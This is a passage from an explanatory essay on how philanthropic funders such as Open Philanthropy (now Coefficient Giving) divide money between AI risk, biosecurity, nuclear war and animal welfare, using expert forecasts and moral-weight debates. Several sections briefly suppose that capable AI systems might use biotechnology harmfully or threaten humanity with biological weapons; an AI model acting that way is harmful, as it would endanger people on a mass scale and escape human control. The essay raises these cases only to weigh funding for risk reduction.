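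Two years later, staff compared actual grants, as Karnofsky described in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* in early 2023. Open Philanthropy had paused most new long-termist grants in November 2022, after other funders linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell. The leaders of the AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community teams each ranked their grants from the previous 18 months by asking, for any two grants, which they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the lists into one ranking, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and divided it into tiers. From then on, staff would fund anything as good as the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. About 55% of the earlier spending would have met this standard.

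A ranking like this is enough to divide a budget, even if nobody can say how much risk each grant removes. Its weak point is merging the lists from different fields. A team leader can compare two biosecurity grants from experience, but someone still has to decide whether the tenth-best biosecurity grant is better than the tenth-best AI grant. The ranking relied on rough estimates and intuition for such comparisons. Karnofsky said he had seen several attempts to calculate value per dollar formally, and none had produced recommendations he trusted more than his informal ones.

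Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme, made another rough comparison in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%, and didn't think AI was more than ten times as important as biosecurity. For someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, these figures make AI 10 to 30 times as important, so his tenfold limit holds only at the top of his range. He thought the neglect of biosecurity and the availability of practical solutions could make up the difference even for that person. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological scenarios.

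How much a problem's neglect matters depends on how fast returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a field's money does the same amount of good, and the value of the next dollar is proportional to the importance of the problem divided by the money already spent on it. The next dollar then does as much good on a problem that is ten times as important but already has ten times the money. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, two people thought logarithmic returns were a reasonable guess for AI safety. Another doubted that the field had any easy early gains to use up, because it was still so immature, and wasn't sure that its past work had done more good than harm.

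The measure also has to cover different kinds of disaster. Pandemics harm people mostly by killing them, while advanced AI could also do lasting damage to how people are governed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked about both in the spring of 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance, if AI progress is rapid, that at least two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A count of deaths would leave this out. "The odds of a good long-run future" would include it, but staff would then have to decide how much pandemic risk is as bad as a given risk of dictatorship.

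These are serious problems, but they are about which numbers to use. Karnofsky, Cotra and Snyder-Beattie all accepted that the two causes could be compared, and a funder that gave them separate budgets would still need a way to decide how much to give each.

### Dangers that can both be real

Dividing money in proportion to credence works for mutually exclusive beliefs. But a person can think that AI and pandemics are both likely to cause a catastrophe this century, or that neither is.

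The split of money between AI and biosecurity should depend on how much grants in each area would reduce the risk, not just on how likely each catastrophe is. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from pandemics at 2%. Those estimates alone don't justify giving AI five times as much money. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk from AI, but a stockpile of masks would halve the risk from pandemics, the masks would be the better purchase.

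The beliefs do conflict if they are rephrased as "the next $10 million would do more good in AI" and "the next $10 million would do more good in biosecurity." But funders who divide money in proportion to their credence in these two claims ignore how much better one option might be. Suppose the AI grant has a 30% chance of removing ten units of risk and a 70% chance of achieving nothing, while the biosecurity grant is certain to remove two units. The funder is 70% confident that biosecurity is better, although the AI grant removes three units on average. A funder who measures both risks on the same scale should choose AI first and move to biosecurity when the next AI grant would remove fewer than two units on average.

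Some people would refuse to make that calculation because they don't trust the 30%. They might accept a figure based on past pandemics but not one based on arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Disagreement over method was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for separating worldviews in 2018, and here it could justify separate buckets for people who trust speculative estimates and people who don't. Whether that would separate AI from biosecurity depends on how speculative each cause is.

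### How the threats affect each other

Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in the spring of 2026 and expected to give more than $100 million to the field that year. According to the invitation, AI could increase biological risk by lowering the barriers for people who want novel biological weapons, and increasingly capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. The invitation described mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes that even well-intentioned researchers might create, as a separate danger.

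The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) tried to measure the first effect. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of specialists on a test of virology knowledge. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but the researchers found that one model had already done it by April 2025.

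If those risks stayed the same every year, the chance of such an epidemic within ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. Such an epidemic would be much smaller than COVID-19, so the figures are more useful for judging how AI changes the danger than for estimating the chance of a global catastrophe. The experts also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. In another scenario, AI raised the yearly risk to 1.25%, and combining protections on AI models with checks by suppliers of synthetic genetic material brought it back to 0.4%.

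The overlap affects grants as well as forecasts. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his biosecurity team was working on guardrails for AI models. He also thought good pandemic defences could make biological weapons less attractive to a hostile AI system, because threatening people who can protect themselves achieves less. He wanted to put his team's defensive plan in place within about two and a half years, partly because AI might speed up the development of biological weapons.

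Teams with separate AI and biosecurity budgets could misjudge grants that reduce both risks. Suppose each team funds a project only if it removes at least ten units of risk per $1 million. A $1 million project removes six units by making people less likely to start a pandemic and six by making it harder for an AI system to threaten humanity. Its total of 12 is enough, but if each team counts only its own six, both reject it. The teams could also make the opposite mistake and count the same benefit twice. If the risk from AI is 10%, the risk from pandemics is 3%, and both figures include the same two percentage points from AI-assisted pandemics, the total is 11%, not 13%.

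Interaction isn't enough to justify putting two causes in one budget, because AI interacts with almost everything. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow. Few people would conclude that fraud prevention and pandemic preparedness need a common budget. Some participants thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others thought the dangers that didn't involve AI were still substantial. If the first group is right, interaction would justify merging AI with every other risk. Interaction is a good reason for the AI and biosecurity teams to work together and to count the whole benefit of a shared project, but they could do that with separate budgets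 by each paying half.

### Familiar evidence and contested forecasts

The best argument for separating the causes is that pandemics keep happening, whereas nobody has seen a global catastrophe caused by AI. Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate by the think tank Center for Global Development that there is about a 50% chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Chappell's buckets separate reliable improvements from long shots, but he could see a case for a further division between moderate and extreme speculation. He called pandemic preparedness a solid intermediate cause, far more robust than AI risk work but lower in expected value.

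Forecasts show how much opinions differ. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later summarized the participants' forecasts of catastrophe. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why.

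| Who was asked | Outcome | AI | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – |
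| Specialists worried about AI, in the project on disagreement | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | – |
| Sceptics in the same project, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | – |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Catastrophe that threatens human survival, in our lifetimes | – | 1–3% |

The superforecasters of 2022 thought AI and biology were about equally dangerous. The AI specialists' estimate of the risk from AI was almost six times the superforecasters', and in the project on disagreement, the worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. A funder's view of the two causes therefore depends heavily on whose estimate of AI risk it accepts.

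Past accuracy hasn't settled whether to believe the specialists or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Accuracy on short-term questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy about events in 2100.

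The speed of AI progress explains part of the gap. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe from AI and from any cause. In the slow-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. That share rose to about 67% in the rapid-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. A funder that expects rapid progress therefore has a reason to favour work on AI risk even if its moral beliefs stay the same.

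The biological forecasts are less reliable than they look. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the tournament's organisers feared spreading dangerous information, so they put questions about natural and engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead of the main debate. Participants therefore didn't argue over those figures in the same way. Snyder-Beattie's 1% to 3% is also much more pessimistic than the superforecasters' 1.8%, because he meant a catastrophe that could end humanity, whereas most people could survive the kind the superforecasters had in mind.

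The familiar evidence for biosecurity is mainly about pandemics like COVID-19. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) called their estimates of extinction risk from biotechnology rough and initial. They thought biological weapons might be unlikely to cause human extinction, but that reducing the risk could still have great expected value because extinction would cut off all future generations. The argument for work on AI has the same structure, so a person who rejects arguments based on small probabilities of enormous losses would have to give up much biosecurity work too.

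Cotra's examples also suggest that a funder who wants to separate speculative grants from reliable ones would have to split both AI and biosecurity. In 2021 she described Open Philanthropy as moving from three large worldviews towards 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each bucket, then also consider how speculative it was and how quickly they would learn whether it worked. Faster vaccine manufacturing did well because experts understood it and progress was visible. Paying unproven people to study machine learning so that they could work on AI safety did worse, but bunkers for surviving a biological or nuclear disaster might give even less feedback.

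### Benefits to people alive now

Biosecurity seems to have a second justification that work on AI risk lacks. Masks, clean indoor air and faster vaccines would help in an ordinary pandemic, so they can appeal to donors who have no interest in the distant future.

If saving the world costs $200 trillion, as Cotra estimated, then saving each of the eight billion people alive costs $25,000. Assuming each has another 40 years to live, this is about $625 per year of life, roughly six times Karnofsky's 2016 figure for malaria nets. On this rough comparison, a donor who cared only about people alive now should buy nets. But Cotra's estimate was conservative, and including the smaller, more likely pandemics it left out could close the gap.

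Benefits to living people can also justify AI work, if the forecasts are right. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so these figures imply at least 8 million expected deaths with slow progress and 40 million with rapid progress. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, an economics paper, makes a similar argument in monetary terms. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on prevention, if the spending worked. The paper compares this with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during COVID-19 to deal with a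 mortality risk of about 0.3%.

It is much harder to check whether spending works for AI than for masks. One commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* had helped to produce models in which AI safety saved living people more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but those models assumed logarithmic returns. Concern for people alive now is therefore a reason to separate AI from biosecurity only for donors who doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk from AI, or who think the risk is very small.

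Some biosecurity projects do most of their good in ordinary pandemics, so a long-termist standard applied to both AI and biosecurity would undervalue them. A funder can move those projects to its global health budget, as Open Philanthropy did with some antiviral research, and keep the rest of biosecurity in the same budget as AI.

### When one cause crowds out the other

In a shared budget, growth in AI safety can reduce the money for biosecurity even if biosecurity proposals get no worse. If the number of strong AI proposals doubles and the budget doesn't change, staff have to raise the standard for funding any proposal. Karnofsky gave the longer list of proposals as one reason for raising the standard in 2023.

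Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, opened a small fund called the Emerging Challenges Fund to anyone who wanted to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. It listed about $1.3 million in new grants from the fund in 2024. Of this, $733,000 went to six groups working on the European Union's AI Act. The only grant described as biosecurity work was $150,000 for advice on biosecurity and AI policy together. This doesn't prove that AI crowded out good biosecurity projects, because the AI Act needed attention that year and the fund's managers may have been right about where the money would do the most good.

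Crowding out is not a problem if staff can measure the value of grants accurately, because the money goes where it removes the most risk. But errors can skew spending. Suppose 100 AI grants and 100 biosecurity grants are equally good, but estimates for AI are much less accurate. The highest-scoring grants will mostly be AI grants that staff have overestimated, so a funder that always picks the highest score will spend too much on AI, even if its estimates are right on average. It could reduce this error by moving every uncertain estimate towards the average before comparing grants, or by reserving some money for biosecurity.

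However, if AI safety ran short of good people to fund, large purchases for biosecurity might take most of the money left in a shared budget. Cotra chose biosecurity for the last-dollar estimate because it could absorb so much money. Snyder-Beattie's plan for masks, protected buildings, detection and medical treatments could also use far more than his team was spending in 2025.

### Where other funders draw the line

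Longview Philanthropy offered large donors private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy, but none for biosecurity. In November 2025, it said it would begin the next year with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. Longview addressed biology partly through its AI work, and one of its research topics in 2025 was how far AI systems could speed up biological misuse. Its Emerging Challenges Fund combined the risks for smaller donors, but Longview announced in 2026 that the fund was closing after giving away more than $3.5 million in about four years. The final round would include donations received by 30 September.

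Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has a single fund for nuclear weapons, biosecurity, advanced AI and other threats. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* reports that the fund gave $1.67 million to ten organisations that year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases, is at the other extreme. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations* lists it among the large organisations outside the effective altruism movement. A funder like CEPI can count every life that a vaccine saves and never has to compare vaccines with AI research, but it also can't move money to AI if that would do more good.

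These divisions suit different donors. Someone who gives $100 to a combined fund relies on its managers to judge which risk matters most, while someone who gives $1 million for nuclear policy has already decided. The variety of divisions shows that experienced funders who worry about the same kinds of catastrophe can reasonably group them differently, though it doesn't show that any one grouping is correct.

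Nuclear war is the hardest case for Coefficient Giving's grouping. It meets Coefficient Giving's definition of a global catastrophic risk, which depends on the scale and severity of the harm to people, not its source. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for either AI or biology. Yet Coefficient Giving says it focuses mainly on advanced AI and bioengineering, which might create new risks as technology advances. Its biosecurity fund also covers pandemics, which are much older than nuclear weapons, so novelty can't fully explain this focus.

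One possible reason is that nuclear war might kill a large part of humanity without ending civilisation, so a long-termist could rank it below AI despite its higher probability. Another, which Open Philanthropy gave in 2014, is that the field already had other funders. That may no longer be a good reason. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge helped to start a consortium of nuclear funders, which Longview described as a $10 million effort to revive nuclear philanthropy. Founders Pledge thought the most promising nuclear projects had long needed more money than individual funders could provide.

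Both reasons are about how much good the next dollar would do, and neither requires a different worldview. The principle behind the category therefore covers more than the two causes that dominate it. A funder that followed the principle would compare nuclear grants with AI and biosecurity grants again whenever funding in any of these fields changed, rather than leave nuclear war out by habit.

### One scale without one fixed sum

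The arguments for grouping AI and biosecurity support comparing them on one scale, but give much less support to funding both from one fixed sum. People often treat these two ideas as the same.

Suppose a funder accepts any grant that removes at least ten units of risk per $1 million. This year, $500 million of AI grants and $100 million of biosecurity grants meet this standard. Next year, $800 million of AI grants meet it, and still $100 million of biosecurity grants. If the funder's budget is fixed at $600 million, it has to raise its standard, and biosecurity might fall to $70 million. If it keeps the same standard instead, it spends $900 million, and biosecurity still gets $100 million. The extra $300 million comes out of later years' budgets, so the funder gives up the weakest grants it would otherwise have made in those years, whatever their cause.

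Karnofsky drew a similar distinction in 2023. In theory, he preferred to estimate the value of the last grant and fund everything better than it. In practice, Open Philanthropy started from its capital. He assumed that long-termist causes would receive 30% to 50% of all its money and calculated what they could spend each year. At an annual return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital a year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would do so in 50. He then chose a standard for grants that let spending roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate. AI and biosecurity were judged on the same scale and drew on the same long-run supply of money, but their total spending that year was flexible.

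This flexibility matters more if the need for money comes in bursts. Cotra expected the best AI opportunities to be concentrated in the five or ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody would know enough about what was needed before then, and other funders might have plenty of money in the field later. A fixed annual sum shared by both causes would leave the least money for biosecurity in those years, when AI might also be making biological weapons easier to develop.

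A long-termist bucket has limited money even over several decades, so a very large AI programme could eventually leave little for biosecurity. A funder worried about this can reserve some money for biosecurity and continue to compare the two causes. If the next AI grant would remove 12 units of risk per $1 million and the next biosecurity grant only 10, reserving $50 million for biosecurity gives up about 100 units of risk reduction. The funder can then decide whether protection against errors in its AI estimates is worth that much. Without a common scale, it could still reserve the $50 million, but it would not know how much risk reduction it was giving up.

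## How animal-inclusive views got their own bucket

A funder can compare AI risk grants with biosecurity grants by estimating how much risk each one removes. Comparing grants that help hens with grants that help people is harder, because the answer depends almost entirely on a hen's moral weight, which nobody knows how to measure.

The 2016 figure of $100 for a year of human life was GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation. For the figure of one cent for a year of hen life, Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. Karnofsky assumed that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, equivalent to half a year of hen life, so a dollar bought about 100 hen-years.

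The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if a hen-year matters as much as a human year, and no good at all if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally. If a human year matters 10 to 100 times as much as a hen-year, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good. The two do equal good per dollar only if a hen-year counts for one ten-thousandth of a human year. Karnofsky thought the true ratio was unlikely to fall in the "precise, narrow range" that would make them similar.

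A single ranking is therefore unlikely to give a balanced result. Suppose a funder raises a hen's weight from 1/100,000 of a human's to 1/1,000. Both figures are tiny, and nobody has good grounds for choosing between them, but the change takes the campaigns from a tenth as good as the nets to ten times as good. Even if returns diminish so that ten times the money does only twice the good in either cause, a tenfold lead still gives the better cause 96% of the budget.

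### What counted as animal-inclusive

Open Philanthropy's 2018 threshold of 1% applied to most "relevant" species of fish, birds and mammals, meaning those a funder could help cheaply. On the 2016 figures, 1% is a hundred times the weight at which hen campaigns and nets are equally cost-effective. Anyone who gave a hen more than 1% of a human's weight, whether 2% or 50%, would therefore strongly favour the campaigns. But someone who gave a hen 0.1% would fall below the threshold and still favour the campaigns by ten to one, so Karnofsky's simplification works only if such people are rare.

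Separate yes-or-no questions about cows, chickens and fish would have produced up to eight worldviews instead of two. Most would have been unnecessary, because a donor who values a hen at 2% of a human and a fish at 1% can compare a hen grant with a fish grant. The human-centric view differs because it gives animals no weight.

People could hold the human-centric view because they distrusted explicit moral weights or felt special obligations to humans. Karnofsky didn't accept confidence that animals lack consciousness as a reason, because he thought no existing evidence could justify that confidence. He would have handled doubt about animal consciousness with the default approach, using probabilities on a single scale.

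So moral doubt about whether hens' pain counts called for a second bucket, but factual doubt about whether they feel pain didn't. This distinction is hard to apply. The woman in *Moral Uncertainty* can't tell whether her doubt about chickens is factual or moral, so she wouldn't know which procedure to follow.

### Why not average the two views

Averaging gives opposite results depending on whether the unit is a human life or a hen life. The table shows how large the reversal is at the 2016 costs, assuming that a hen is worth 1% of a human on the animal-inclusive view. On the human-centric view, a human is worth an astronomical number of hens, which the table sets at a trillion.

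| Credence in the animal-inclusive view | Value measured in human lives | Value measured in hen lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hen campaigns are 10 times as good as nets | Nets are 90 million times as good as hen campaigns |
| 90% | Hen campaigns are 90 times as good as nets | Nets are 10 million times as good as hen campaigns |

The animal-inclusive view values a hen at 1% of a human, so a funder with 10% credence in it values a hen at 0.1% of a human on average. The campaigns buy 10,000 hen-years for the price of one human year, so by this count they do ten times as much good as the nets. If the funder counts in hens instead, the 90% credence in the human-centric view makes a human worth 900 billion hens on average, and the nets do far more good.

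When value is measured in human lives, a 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view is enough to direct the money to hens, but when it is measured in hen lives, a 10% credence in the human-centric view is enough to direct it to people. Karnofsky preferred the human unit because of an intuition that more value is at stake in the world if the animal-inclusive view is right.

Averaging is also unfair to people who distrust the numbers. A donor might object that nobody can estimate a hen's moral weight and that funders shouldn't act on such guesses. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the objection is sound, in which case hens count for nothing, and a 10% chance that hens count for 10% of a human. The average is 1%, so the hen campaigns are still 100 times as good as the nets. The objection would change the funder's choice only if the funder were more than 99.9% sure of it. Speculative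 estimates of the far future raise the same circularity, and Open Philanthropy knew of no method that would be fair whether or not the objection was sound.

With the averaged weight of 0.5%, the hen campaigns had a 50-fold lead over GiveWell's charities on the 2016 figures and a 2,500-fold lead in Open Philanthropy's example of a $100 million budget. The example assumes that each dollar improves the lives of 200 chickens for five years, or 1,000 chicken-years, which is ten times the 2016 figure. It also assumes that GiveWell's charities cost five times as much per human year as in the 2016 figures. Despite these differences, nearly all the money goes to hens under either set of assumptions.

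Open Philanthropy also had practical objections to that outcome. Very few organisations worked on animal welfare with a focus on cost-effectiveness, so funding only animal causes would have tied its whole reputation to a small and unusual field. It also hoped to influence how other philanthropists chose causes, and thought its chances of doing so would fall greatly if it funded nothing else. These are reasons not to spend the whole budget on animal causes, but they don't show how much to spend on them.

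### The exception for long-termists

Karnofsky split only the near-termists by whether they count animals. For them, the value of a hen-year compared with a human year determines where nearly all the money goes. Long-termists, whether or not they count animals, would give little to hen campaigns or bed nets, which do little for the distant future. Karnofsky thought that work on catastrophic risks did very well by the metric all long-termists share, the odds of an enlightened, empowered and robust civilisation.

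The metric still works well if factory farming lasts for centuries and then ends. Suppose civilisation will last a million years if it survives this century, and people will give up factory farming after 500 years. To favour the case for helping animals, suppose also that until then the suffering on farms cancels out everything good about human life. A grant that ends factory farming 200 years early adds 200 good years. A grant that raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points adds about 1,000 good years in expectation. Even a long-termist who cares greatly about animals should prefer the second grant.

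But suppose factory farming will never end unless someone changes people's attitudes early. Then survival alone is worth nothing to a long-termist who values animals, while a 0.1-point increase in the chance of abolition is worth about 1,000 good years. A long-termist who gives animals no weight would value the two grants the other way round.

Long-termists who are unsure whether animals matter could still accept the shared metric if an enlightened future civilisation would work out the answer. Those who are already certain might not, because that civilisation could reach the opposite conclusion.

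Artificial minds are a harder case. Some researchers think future software could have experiences, and a civilisation that lasted long enough might contain far more digital minds than people. A future with ten billion happy people and ten trillion miserable digital minds would be a success if only humans matter, but it could be a catastrophe if the digital minds matter too. A long-termist can't dismiss this disagreement as affecting only a few centuries, since digital minds could make up most of the population for most of history.

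The disagreement might also affect grants made today. To someone who values only humans, research on restricting AI systems is good if it makes people safer at a reasonable price. Someone who thinks the systems might suffer would also consider whether the restrictions harm them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the moral status of AI, thought the most important decisions about moral weight would come later, after AI had helped develop mature sciences of mind. If he is right, a funder can mostly leave the question to the future, as Karnofsky's metric does. But if companies create large numbers of AI systems that might suffer before anyone understands them, the funder already has to make a choice that is obscured by merging the two long-termist views. Chappell has proposed a bucket defined by suffering, which could cover AI systems as well as animals.

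### Berger's explanation

In 2021 Berger gave a less technical account in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Some people think a day of suffering in a cage is about as bad for a chicken as for a human, and others would trade any number of chicken-days for one human experience. Berger said that weighting these views by their probabilities was chaotic and likely to leave a funder focused either entirely on chickens or not on them at all. He thought both results were misguided. He had no rigorous philosophical argument for a position in between, but he didn't trust philosophy enough to consider that a devastating objection.

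Wiblin asked why Open Philanthropy didn't add more worldviews. Berger preferred few, because a common metric lets a funder conclude, for instance, that health work is consistently more valuable than education. A funder that diversified at every opportunity would reproduce the world's range of opinions and have no perspective of its own. A separate worldview felt necessary to him when one consideration was "threatening to swamp the whole calculation".

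Berger's example was economic growth. Staff estimated that the best advocacy for growth was roughly as good as GiveWell's top charities, so it could compete with them on the same scale. If they had estimated that any work on growth was a million times as good as saving a life, Berger might have given growth its own share of the portfolio, perhaps 20%, though he called that figure totally made up.

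By this standard, whether a view gets a bucket depends partly on how extreme its conclusions are. Berger acknowledged that the results were "pretty post-hoc". The rule looks arbitrary if the funder trusts its estimates, because it would then be refusing to fully fund the most valuable causes, but it makes more sense if extreme estimates are usually wrong. After the organisation became Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that it too faced the problem of taking expected-value estimates literally, which was one of many reasons he still found worldview diversification attractive.

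A funder could instead correct the estimates. Karnofsky expected such a correction to narrow the gap between hens and nets, though he didn't know by how much. Suppose that causes typically differ in value by a factor of about ten, and that estimates of the difference are typically wrong by a factor of ten too. A standard statistical correction would then halve the number of zeros in the estimated ratio, reducing an advantage of 10,000 to 100. Hens would still be far ahead, so a funder that wanted to keep buying nets would need some other reason.

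Berger's department, Global Health and Wellbeing, included farm animal welfare. According to Open Philanthropy, staff tended to judge the department's grants by how much they increased health or wellbeing worldwide. That standard would cover farm animals' wellbeing if read broadly.

The department compared human causes on a common scale but left animals off it. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024) describes the scale, whose unit is the value of one extra dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Doubling anyone's income for a year is worth about 35,000 units, and an exchange rate converts years of healthy life into the same units. Oehlsen treats farm animal welfare separately, while acknowledging in a footnote that the department's name includes it. The method assumes that the costs and outcomes of different grants are similar enough to compare usefully. Open Philanthropy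 was willing to assume this when comparing malaria with lead poisoning, but not when comparing malaria with the caging of farm animals.

### Simnegar's challenge

Ariel Simnegar argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that Open Philanthropy should raise animal welfare's share of near-termist money over several years until it was a majority. That share had averaged 17% a year. Simnegar relied on research by Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had given $315,500 in 2021 for work on moral weights, partly to inform its own choices between causes.

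Rethink Priorities had estimated how strongly different species can feel pleasure and pain. Simnegar summarised its result for chickens this way: hurting one is probably about a third as bad as hurting a human in a similar way. Combined with estimates of how many hens the campaigns helped, this implied that the average cage-free campaign was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the next campaign were only a tenth as cost-effective as the average, it would still be about 100 times as cost-effective as those charities.

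The research assumed that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Simnegar argued that relaxing these assumptions would close the gap only if the funder took an extreme view, such as that pleasure and pain make up only 0.1% of what matters in a human life, or that a unit of human welfare is worth 1,000 times the same amount in an animal. The funder could also combine milder versions of both, such as 1% and ten times. Simnegar found such views hard to believe, because people in severe pain often think it outweighs most of the good things in their lives.

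Simnegar also pointed out that AI risk had received a majority of the long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021 despite being controversial. This was a response to an objection Open Philanthropy might make, that a controversial cause shouldn't receive most of a worldview's money. The comparison shows that controversy alone wasn't the obstacle, but not that animals should receive a majority, because Open Philanthropy was willing to rank AI against biosecurity on one scale and hadn't decided to do the same for hens and people.

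Coefficient Giving's Emily Oehlsen, who then led Global Health and Wellbeing grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, replied that animal and human work each had its own rough bar for funding. Staff tried to equalise returns within each area but not between the two, and they were unsure whether they should do both. If they became confident that they should, and the differences were large, she expected the allocation to change, with plenty of notice for programme staff.

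She also disputed the size of the gap, which Open Philanthropy put at no more than a factor of ten, within its margin of error. As she understood Simnegar's figure of 1,000, it implied that moving one chicken to better conditions for about ten months was worth a year of human life. She gave three reasons for a lower estimate:

- Open Philanthropy had already funded many of the strongest campaigns, and it thought the next grant would do about a fifth as much good as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's figure.
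- It assumed a narrower range between an animal's best and worst experiences.
- It used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities, based partly on earlier work by its own researcher Luke Muehlhauser.

The first reason reduces the gap from 1,000 to 200. The other two would have to shrink it by another factor of at least 20 to bring it down to ten. Oehlsen wouldn't publish the exact numbers, because staff were very uncertain about them and she didn't want readers to give them too much weight. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the most important part of the calculation.

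Simnegar pointed out that Karnofsky had once thought the two causes were unlikely to be similarly cost-effective. If Oehlsen's estimate was right, they were now fairly close, which weakens one argument for separate buckets. By Berger's test, a cause needs its own bucket when it would swamp everything else, and a lead of less than tenfold, within the margin of error, may be too small to do that. The objections about units and distrust of estimates still apply, however close the two figures are.

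Shulman raised the problem of units again in the comments, using the example of an elephant and a fruit fly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that welfare grows with the amount of computation in a brain, so that an elephant's welfare is a million times as important as a fly's, and a 99% chance that the two are equal. The elephant is worth about 10,000 units on average if the fly is fixed at one unit, but the fly is worth 0.99 units on average if the elephant is fixed at one. He thought Rethink Priorities had largely determined its conclusions in advance by measuring animals against a fixed human value.

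Rethink Priorities replied that other hypotheses point the opposite way. For example, a more intelligent animal might need less intense pain to keep it out of danger. The researchers didn't want an unlikely theory to dominate the result just because it gave humans the greatest advantage, but they promised to think more about the problem.

Shulman nevertheless favoured extra money for animal welfare over Open Philanthropy's other Global Health and Wellbeing grants, because so few funders supported it. Simnegar's follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (2024), noted that most of the critics agreed that the next dollar would do more good in animal welfare than in global health. One critic, who preferred to weight animals by neuron count, still found animal charities about ten times as good as global health charities. That supports giving animals more than 17%, but whether they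 should get a majority depends on how quickly returns fall as the budget grows.

### What the donors stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several smaller areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. It said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it was probably passing up significant opportunities.

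Berger shared the news of the withdrawal on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). A commenter listed wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and digital minds among the areas affected. The farm animal budget stayed the same, and money that had gone to farmed invertebrates would go to other farm animal work.

Moskovitz explained in the comments that each new area took his energy and attention as well as money. After long thought, he remained unconvinced that he should fund insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs. He also worried that work on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI safety was mainly about machines becoming conscious. When readers took him to be worried about publicity, he objected that they were ignoring his other reasons. One critic answered that a community trying to control AI systems should ask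 whether those systems matter morally.

Having a separate bucket didn't fully protect animal-inclusive work. The donors had always had the final say over how much each bucket received, and in 2024 they also ruled out some work that an animal-inclusive worldview might recommend. Insects and shrimp are so numerous that even a small moral weight could put them ahead of hens, just as hens had come out ahead of people. The 2018 definition mentioned only fish, birds and mammals, so it didn't settle whether a funder who counts hens must apply the same reasoning to smaller animals. Shulman thought this reasoning could eventually favour thermostats or electrons.

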